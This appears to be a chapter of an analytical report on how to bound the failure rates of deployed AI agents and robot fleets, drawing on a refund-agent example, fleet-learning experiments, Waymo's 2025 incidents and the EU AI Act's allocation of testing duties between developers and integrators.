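The premise that future use will resemble past use fails here. The chatbot had no payment tool, so none of the 30 million conversations included a decision to pay. That leaves zero relevant trials, and 3/0 sets no upper limit on the failure rate. The agent has the same weights as the chatbot but new tools, new instructions and probably a new harness. Its customers may also change to include more fraudsters, who had little to gain by tricking a chatbot that could not pay.

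Conservative Bayesian inference does not let the retailer use the chatbot's record to show that the agent is safe. The retailer would need some confidence that the agent is no worse than the chatbot at avoiding wrong payments. The chatbot's failure rate is exactly zero because it cannot pay anyone, so the agent could match it only by never making a wrong payment, and nobody has grounds to be 90% confident that it never will.

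The record is still useful for failures that both systems can have, such as insulting a customer or misstating the returns policy. The vendor could also look for chats in which the model promised a refund that the policy forbids. If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen refund conversations and found no such promise, the rate of forbidden promises would probably be below one in 10,000. That result is evidence about payments only if a model that seldom promises a forbidden refund will also seldom issue one. The chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because GPT-5.5 resisted attack far better on its own than in a harness.

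The retailer would do better to start a record in which the agent proposes refunds and staff approve each one. Every proposal then counts as exposure, and a wrong one loses no money if somebody catches it. Three months without a wrong proposal would support the same limit as a clean replay of three months' logs, one in 10,000, but only if staff compare every proposal with the order record. If they catch only half of the wrong ones, reaching that limit takes six months. Removing the approval step changes the use again, because customers may try more tricks once they learn that refunds are paid immediately. To keep its losses small, the retailer can first remove the step only for refunds under $50 and start a new count at that point.

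## Fleet learning and faults shared by every copy

A thousand shops running the same agent would take only three months to collect the 30 million refund requests that one retailer would need 250 years to collect. A fleet (all the deployed copies of one model or machine) can therefore supply evidence that no single user could. Its logs can also be used to train a better model.

These two uses conflict because evidence accumulates only while the system stays the same, and retraining changes it. If the developer retrains the agent every month, no version collects more than ten million.

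### How 96 robots trained one policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots trained one shared policy, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. People first taught the policy by demonstrating each task and by taking over when a robot went wrong. After that, all the movements used for training came from the robots themselves:

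1. A robot attempts the task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or failure and resets the scene.
2. The software adds successful attempts to a shared store.
3. After a failure, it takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end, and finds the ten successful attempts with the most similar passages.
4. It trains the policy more often on the movements in and around those passages. It never trains on the failed movements.
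5. The robots receive the updated policy and continue.

If one robot keeps fumbling the lid of the box, for example, the policy trains more on moments when other robots closed it properly. With 16 robots packing phones, switching off the search for similar passages lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

The researchers tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. These are the results for the largest fleet used on each task:

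| Task | Training robots | Success before fleet learning | Success after | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.4–99.9% |
| T-shirts | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 94.1–99.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 92.9–99.1% |
| Stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 87.4–96.6% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 94.1–99.5% |

The improvement is clear on every task except flowers, where there was little room to improve. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the benefit may come from having more data rather than more robots.

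The intervals treat the 120 trials as independent, although they came from only two robots, and robots of the same model can differ. During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Testing only two robots cannot establish how often the policy would fail on a machine like robot 6. Both test robots were also AgiBot G2s, so the results don't measure how well the policy transfers to a different robot body.

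The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day using a series of policies, because they received a new version after every 500 training steps. The final policy's failure rate therefore has to be estimated from its 120 test trials. Two of them failed, which puts the rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

### What an update does to the old record

The strictest response to an update is to discard the old version's record, as IEC 61508's "proven in use" conditions require. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too severe because small changes rarely reduce reliability much, though they can. They use conservative Bayesian inference to combine the old and new versions' records, starting from the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse.

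The grounds for that confidence depend on the kind of update. Suppose the retailer adds a separate program that can only block refunds. Any wrong refund that still gets through would also have got through before, so the old record can only overstate the new rate of wrong payments. The program may also block valid refunds, which the retailer would have to count separately. Fixing a known bug gives weaker grounds because, as Salako and colleagues point out, fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. They suggest basing the confidence on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. Retraining may be the hardest case, because it can change the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the new data.

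In the robot experiment, six of the 19 policies tested after fleet learning, across five tasks and all fleet sizes, scored lower than the policy they had started from. All six came from fleets of eight robots or fewer. Some of the declines may be chance, but two are too large for that. Phone packing fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots, and phone charging fell from 60% to 40% with two. None of the nine policies from fleets of 16 or more declined. Nine cases without a decline are still compatible with updates doing harm more than a quarter of the time, so they would not justify 90% confidence that the next update will not make the policy worse.

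Even if we are fairly confident that a new software version is no worse than the old one, the old version's record may have little value. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues for a car that moves to a second city applies equally to a second version of its software. If there were a 20% chance that the new version was worse, it would still need a great deal of testing, even if the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. A fleet's logs should include the software version with every decision, as in the logging scheme that Salako and Muhammad describe, to keep the records of different versions separate.

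### When a thousand copies fail together

A shared fault is a defect present in every copy. Suppose a payment company starts sending prices in cents instead of dollars, and an agent misreads them. Every shop that uses the agent will overpay its customers on the same day.

Two fleets of 1,000 copies can have the same average failure rate, one day in 1,000 per copy, even if the copies fail independently in one fleet and all on the same day in the other.

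| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures on a given day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures on the worst day | rarely more than a handful | 1,000 |

The average failure rate is the same in both fleets, so a safety claim that gives only the average doesn't distinguish them. A shared fault is also much harder to detect from usage records. The first fleet will almost certainly have a failure within two weeks, but the second has a 69% chance of going a year without one (0.999³⁶⁵).

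If a fleet of 1,000 copies runs for a year without a failure, a trigger that reaches every copy at once has had only 365 trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.8% per day, which allows about three fleet-wide failures a year. The fleet's owner could count 365,000 separate days of use, and claim a failure rate below one in 120,000 per copy per day, only if the copies failed independently. Even a slight tendency to fail together reduces the evidence: if the correlation between copies is 0.01, a day's use of all 1,000 gives about as much evidence as a day's use of 91 independent copies.

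Uncertainty about a design is also shared by every copy, so adding copies doesn't average it out. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a system with a 90% chance of having a failure rate of one in ten million missions and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in 100. Its expected failure rate is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the design is bad. If 1,000 copies each perform one mission, there will probably be no failures if the design is good and around ten if it is bad.

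### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That figure may count stalls rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across all its cities. People had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

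Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. On the day it describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote staff can answer a total of 2,400 requests an hour, and 1,000 cars each send one request an hour. The staff are busy less than half the time. If a power cut makes each car send six requests an hour, the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, and a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits 90 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has per car.

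Some of the stalled robotaxis also blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The harm from a shared failure can therefore grow faster than the number of copies that fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

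Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening and had cars back on the roads by Sunday afternoon. The company then began sending every car an update with information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, and they had worked in smaller outages. So a good record with a small fleet can become misleading as the fleet grows, even if the software stays the same. Waymo's crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because a car can stall without hitting anything.

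### A fault in 3,067 cars

An update caused a different fleet-wide fault a few months earlier. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's filing to the US road-safety regulator, estimates that all the recalled cars had the defect.

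The cars already had a feature that stopped them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such behaviour until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as obstructing the school bus and needing to move. Years of correct driving around school buses with earlier versions could not have revealed the fault, because it required both the old feature and the new predictions.

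| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
| 22 September | First known failure |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| 17 October | Regulator opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in steps |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Eight weeks passed between the first known failure and the last installation of the fix. During that time, Waymo cars received 12 citations linked to the fault, but it caused no collisions. Waymo found the first failure through its monitoring, and media reports prompted the regulator's investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

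Incidents continued after the software fix. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Remote staff are also part of the configuration, and a software update does not correct their mistakes.

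### What each stage of a release can detect

In a staged release, a company gives an update to a few copies first and to more of them as evidence accumulates. This limits both the number of failures before someone notices a fault and the size of the worst event. Suppose that a harness maker serves 1,000 shops, each with 100 refund requests a day, and that each stage lasts ten days:

| Shops with the update | Requests in ten days | Chance of exposing a fault that strikes 1 request in 100,000 | Limit on failure rate if no failures | Limit on daily chance of a shared trigger if no failures |
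|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,333 | 26% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,333 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 333,333 | 26% |

If the update sends 1% of refunds to the wrong card, the first stage produces about 100 wrong refunds, while releasing it to every shop at once would produce 10,000 in the same period. The small first stage is good at catching common faults before they affect many refunds, but the larger stages are needed to catch rare ones.

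The last column stays the same because ten days contain only ten chances for a daily trigger, however many shops take part. A stage therefore needs a minimum length as well as a minimum number of uses. It should also last longer than people usually take to notice a failure. If shops find double refunds only in their quarterly accounts, ten days without a report are very little evidence that refunds work correctly. Waymo's August release produced no known school-bus failure until after its broad deployment.

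A small rollout stage can't reveal a fault that depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo could have tested for the confirmation backlog by simulating a thousand cars requesting help at once. A harness maker could test what happens when every shop's agent passes its customers to human staff on the same afternoon.

### Tying the next stage to a bound

Companies often choose the size of the next stage by judgement, but a statistical rule can set it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a clean record supports. The assessor starts with a probability *P* that the system has no fault of the relevant kind and so will never fail in that way. After *T* uses without a failure, the company wants to allow *kT* more. If *y* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first *T* uses,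 the probability that the next *kT* also pass is

*R* = (*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*¹⁺ᵏ) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*)

Nobody knows *y*, so the method uses the value that makes *R* smallest. If *P* is 0.82 and *k* is 1, the worst value of *y* is about 0.475, and *R* is 95%. A retailer that is 82% sure its payment check has no fault can therefore allow as many new refunds in each stage as it has already completed, for example 1,000, then 1,000 more, then 2,000, then 4,000. Each stage could add 20% to the total if the retailer's initial confidence were 50%, or five times the total if it were 92%.

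The 5% risk applies to each stage separately. Over the whole release, the chance of a failure could reach 18%, the retailer's initial doubt.

A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. With *k* equal to 5, one clean year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size. If the fleet instead grows at a steady rate from zero, its total use rises with the square of time, and a clean period of *t* years supports only

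(√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t*

more years, or about 1.45 for each clean year. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a company that doubles its production of vehicles after five years, which cuts the supported period from 7.2 years to 5.8. They also show that a company can soften such a drop by raising production in two steps.

The rule works best for simple systems. A retailer might be 82% sure that a short program for blocking payments has no fault, but nobody could be that sure about a language model. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no fault" with a very low failure rate, but this works only while the planned use is small enough that a failure at that rate is unlikely. A single failure invalidates the argument. An update also invalidates it unless the company can show that the new version is no worse.

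The formula also assumes that uses fail independently, so for a shared trigger the company should count days instead of refunds. With the same 82% confidence, 30 days without a failure support a prediction of another 30, whether ten shops use the update or a thousand. But if the trigger occurs, a thousand shops will lose a hundred times as much as ten, so the company must also limit each stage to the number of shops whose simultaneous failure it could afford.

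## Conditions of use and who must test

A developer doesn't have to predict how its model will behave in every configuration if it limits its safety claim to some of them. A condition of use is a stated requirement that a configuration must meet for the claim to apply. For example, a developer might claim that its model sends fewer than one refund in 10,000 to the wrong card, provided that a program checks each payment against the order. An integrator who leaves out the program can't rely on the claim.

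### Parts designed for no particular car

Car engineers have worked this way for years. A supplier may want to sell braking controllers to carmakers whose cars don't exist yet. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier lists its assumptions about the car, designs and tests the part on those assumptions, and delivers the list with the part. It might assume that the car supplies between 9 and 16 volts, and that another component cuts the motor's power within 20 milliseconds of an error signal.

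The carmaker has to check each assumption against the real car. If the power takes 30 milliseconds to cut out, the carmaker cannot simply rely on the supplier's tests, but it can show that the delay is harmless, fit a faster switch, or ask the supplier to change the controller.

The method suits a braking controller because an engineer can measure a voltage or a delay. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose configuration includes free text.

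### Conditions for the refund agent

A developer that wanted to make a safety claim about refund agents in shoe shops could attach conditions like these:

| Part of the configuration | Condition | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | The developer's own service or one of two named cloud companies | Conformance test at launch and at irregular times afterwards |
| Settings | Medium or high reasoning effort | Settings in each log entry |
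| System prompt | One of five reviewed drafts, with changes only in the blanks | Automatic comparison with the reviewed text |
| Tools | Order lookup and refunds, nothing else | Tool list in each request |
| Memory | None, or past orders only | Exact text sent to the model |
| Harness | One of two named products, in a named version | Version number in each log entry |
| Spending | No refund above the order's price or to a card not on the order; staff approve refunds above $50, or all refunds | A payment program that the model cannot alter |
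| Surroundings | Shoe shops | Product catalogue |
| Logs | Model input, version, settings, tool calls and results, for at least a year | Monthly rerun of 20 logged cases |
| Acceptance test | 3,000 past refund requests with no wrong decision, before launch and after any change | Signature of someone outside the project |

These conditions leave three servers, two settings, five prompts, one set of tools, two kinds of memory, two harnesses and two approval rules, which makes 240 configurations instead of 390,625. Running each of the 240 configurations 300 times takes 72,000 runs, which a developer could manage. Testing all 390,625 the same way would take about 117 million runs.

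Besides shortening the list, the spending condition prevents the model from sending a refund to the wrong card. With the payment program in place, that can happen only if the program or the order record is wrong. But no simple program can tell if a customer has worn the shoes, so the retailer still needs the acceptance test for decisions that take judgement. A test on 3,000 requests, about nine days' worth, with no wrong decisions puts the rate of wrong decisions below one in 1,000.

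### How conditions fail

Some conditions are too vague to check. "Appropriate human oversight" could mean that staff approve every refund or that a manager glances at a weekly total. A useful test is whether two inspectors with the same logs would reach the same verdict on the condition. Other conditions are clear but unverifiable. For example, a retailer cannot show that its harness never drops a record of an earlier refund if its logs contain only the conversation the customer saw.

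The system prompt is the hardest part to specify. A developer can list the permitted tools, but has no definition of a safe prompt that covers everything a shop might write. Small wording changes can have large effects, as when Gringras's most insistent warning about bias cut Mistral's accuracy by 22 points. Using a fixed template only partly avoids the problem, because if it has a blank for the customer's usual complaints, a customer can put almost anything there.

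Integrators may also ignore the conditions. Suppose 95% of uses meet the conditions and fail once in 10,000, while the other 5% break them and fail once in 100. The overall failure rate is then about six in 10,000, and 84% of the failures come from uses that break the conditions. The developer's claim would still be true, but customers would see about six times as many failures as it suggests. A developer could also make its claim look safer by adding conditions that few integrators will meet. Anyone who relies on such a claim therefore needs to know how much real use meets its conditions.

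An integrator who finds strict conditions burdensome may choose a competitor's model or download one that comes with no checks. Developers can make this less likely by matching the conditions to the possible harm, so that few apply to an agent that only looks up orders.

### Enforcement through the API, and without one

A developer that serves its own model can check compliance itself rather than rely on promises. Its API can compare the system prompt and tool descriptions in each request with the versions that passed the acceptance test, and reject the request if they differ. This doesn't require storing the conversation, so the check would also work for customers with zero data retention.

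However, the API receives only a tool's description, and a shop might describe a tool as "update order" when it also sends money. Spending limits therefore belong in the shop's payment software or with its payment company, where they apply regardless of the prompt or the model's output.

Conformance tests cover other conditions, such as the choice of server, but an integrator could pass with one configuration and then run another. Checking that live requests use the tested prompt and tools makes this switch harder.

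None of these controls works on weights that anyone can download, so the developer's only firm control is to delay or withhold the weights. A licence may set conditions, but the developer can enforce them only in court, after it learns of a breach. The developer can also publish a test with its conditions, as Moonshot did with the Kimi Vendor Verifier. A test helps honest integrators and lets their customers ask for the results.

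### What EU law requires now

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that integrators build with them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit decisions, but not the duties on model developers. The dates below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

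| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of new general-purpose models must document them and inform integrators |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines; new chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply (previously 2 August 2026) |
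| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products must comply (previously 2 August 2027) |

A shoe shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, since refunds are not among the listed uses. The retailer would have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the Act's testing duties for high-risk systems would not apply. After the Omnibus, most high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery such as warehouse robots, and the Commission must now write equivalent safety requirements under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

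The model's developer has duties even if the product is not high-risk. According to the European Commission, the developer must provide integrators with documentation of the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and integration requirements, including necessary tools and infrastructure. The developer must also describe the data used for training, testing and validation. This documentation is the closest equivalent in the Act to the list that comes with a braking controller, but the Commission's summary does not mention failure rates or the configurations the developer tested. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

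Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have 14 days to supply the documentation and any necessary clarification, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### When an integrator becomes the provider

The provider of a system or model bears the main duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an integrator that modifies a model can become its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the integrator has to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

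By this measure, a new system prompt, tool set or harness never makes an integrator the model's provider, because none of them involves training. Compressing the weights doesn't either, because it takes far too little computing, yet one of Kadadekar's compressed models had a refusal rate 68 percentage points lower than the original's. The rule is therefore a poor guide to who needs to test again, though it may be a fair way to decide who should document training.

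A different rule applies to high-risk systems. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes a firm the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. The retailer would meet the last condition if it used a vendor's support agent to screen job applicants.

The vendor would then cease to be the provider of that system but would have to help the retailer. The Omnibus spelled out that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore release the party that knows most about the system's failures from sharing what it knows. That seems reasonable for a vendor that never wanted such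 uses, but it also gives every cautious vendor a reason to add the sentence.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier on the information, access and help the supplier will give. Since July 2026, the article has listed AI models among the things supplied. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The developer of a downloadable general-purpose model therefore needs such an agreement with the integrator, but the maker of a free harness does not.

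Agents make such agreements hard to obtain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that an agent may call a web service while it runs, and the owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. An integrator that rents a model through a cloud company may also have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk users if they fear open-ended duties. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared.

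CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification.

### Assumptions that go to the regulator

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter mainly covers weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation, so a refund to the wrong card falls outside it. For the risks it does cover, its approach is close to the car industry's. Developers must consider the software that others may build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They must also report their assumptions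 about how the model will be used and integrated, and the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that it is safe would no longer hold.

The developer must update its report if one of those conditions arises or if the model's integrations change materially. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

The report goes to the AI Office, whereas a carmaker receives the supplier's assumptions directly. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An integrator may therefore break an assumption it has never seen.

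The Code requires developers to monitor their models after release, including inside their own products. For other firms' products, it gives examples of methods, such as user feedback, reporting forms and privacy-preserving logs, and lets the developer choose. Developers must tell integrators about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. They must also keep a description of how others integrate the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it, so a developer that knows little about its customers' configurations has little to record.

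The Code also contains a rule on carry-over from one model to another. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three things are true:

- It foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no difference, for example in tendencies or safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

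The reference model must have been through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in 2025. The developer must also know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model that qualifies does not need testing by outside evaluators.

Using low benchmark scores as evidence of safety makes sense for dangerous abilities. For tendencies, the rule depends on the differences a developer knows about, and a developer that tests less will know of fewer differences. The Code calls for a wider safety margin where information is missing but doesn't specify how wide. Its comparison is also between models rather than configurations, so two models that look equally safe in the developer's harness may not be equally safe in an integrator's.

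### Enforcement in its first months

The Commission gained enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand access to their models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a reporting channel for integrators. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

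Under the amended Act, the AI Office alone generally supervises a system if one corporate group makes both the system and its model. If the retailer builds its agent on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the agent, so no single authority is responsible for the configurations that the model's developer knows least about.

### Who should do the testing

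Developers and integrators hold different evidence and can fix different things:

| Evidence or power | Developer | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals and versions with few refusals | Yes | No |
| Failures in many firms' products | Some, depending on its access to logs | Only its own |
| The full configuration | Prompts and tool descriptions, if it runs the API | Most of it, except the model and often the server |
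| Whether a refund was correct | No | Yes, from its order records |
| Power to retrain the model | Yes | Seldom |
| Power to limit payments | No | Yes |

The main argument for making developers do the testing is that it avoids duplicated work. If a thousand shops each test 3,000 refund requests, they will use three million runs, many of them to learn the same things about the same model. Developers have the staff and computing power to do this once, and only they can correct a fault in the weights. A small shop may not know how to design a test. But a developer would have to guess each shop's tools, customers and policies, and it has no order records to check the results against.

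Integrators have the missing knowledge, and they decide whether the model can pay anyone. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties partly according to control, foreseeability and benefit. For a refund tool, all three point to the retailer, which connected the tool, could foresee wrong payments and saves on staff. But the retailer's own interests will not ensure good testing, because it loses money when the agent overpays and saves money when the agent wrongly refuses a claim. If the retailer designs the acceptance test alone, the test may be strict about overpayments and lenient about wrong refusals.

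Sharing the duty to test makes use of both sides' evidence, but each side may assume that the other has done the work. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents, which suggests that this danger is real. A contract can reduce it by assigning each test to one party and requiring whoever changes a factor to repeat the tests that depend on it. The developer would rerun the 240 configurations for each new version of the model. The harness maker would check that an updated harness still keeps refund records, and the retailer would repeat its acceptance test before adding store credit.

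For the refund agent, dividing the duty this way is better than giving all of it to either side, provided that the parties exchange results as well as conditions. The developer needs to disclose its failure rates and the configurations that produced them, and the retailer needs to report the failures it finds. The AI Act does not clearly require either for an ordinary refund desk, so the retailer would have to negotiate for this exchange, and a single shoe shop has little bargaining power against the developer of a leading model.
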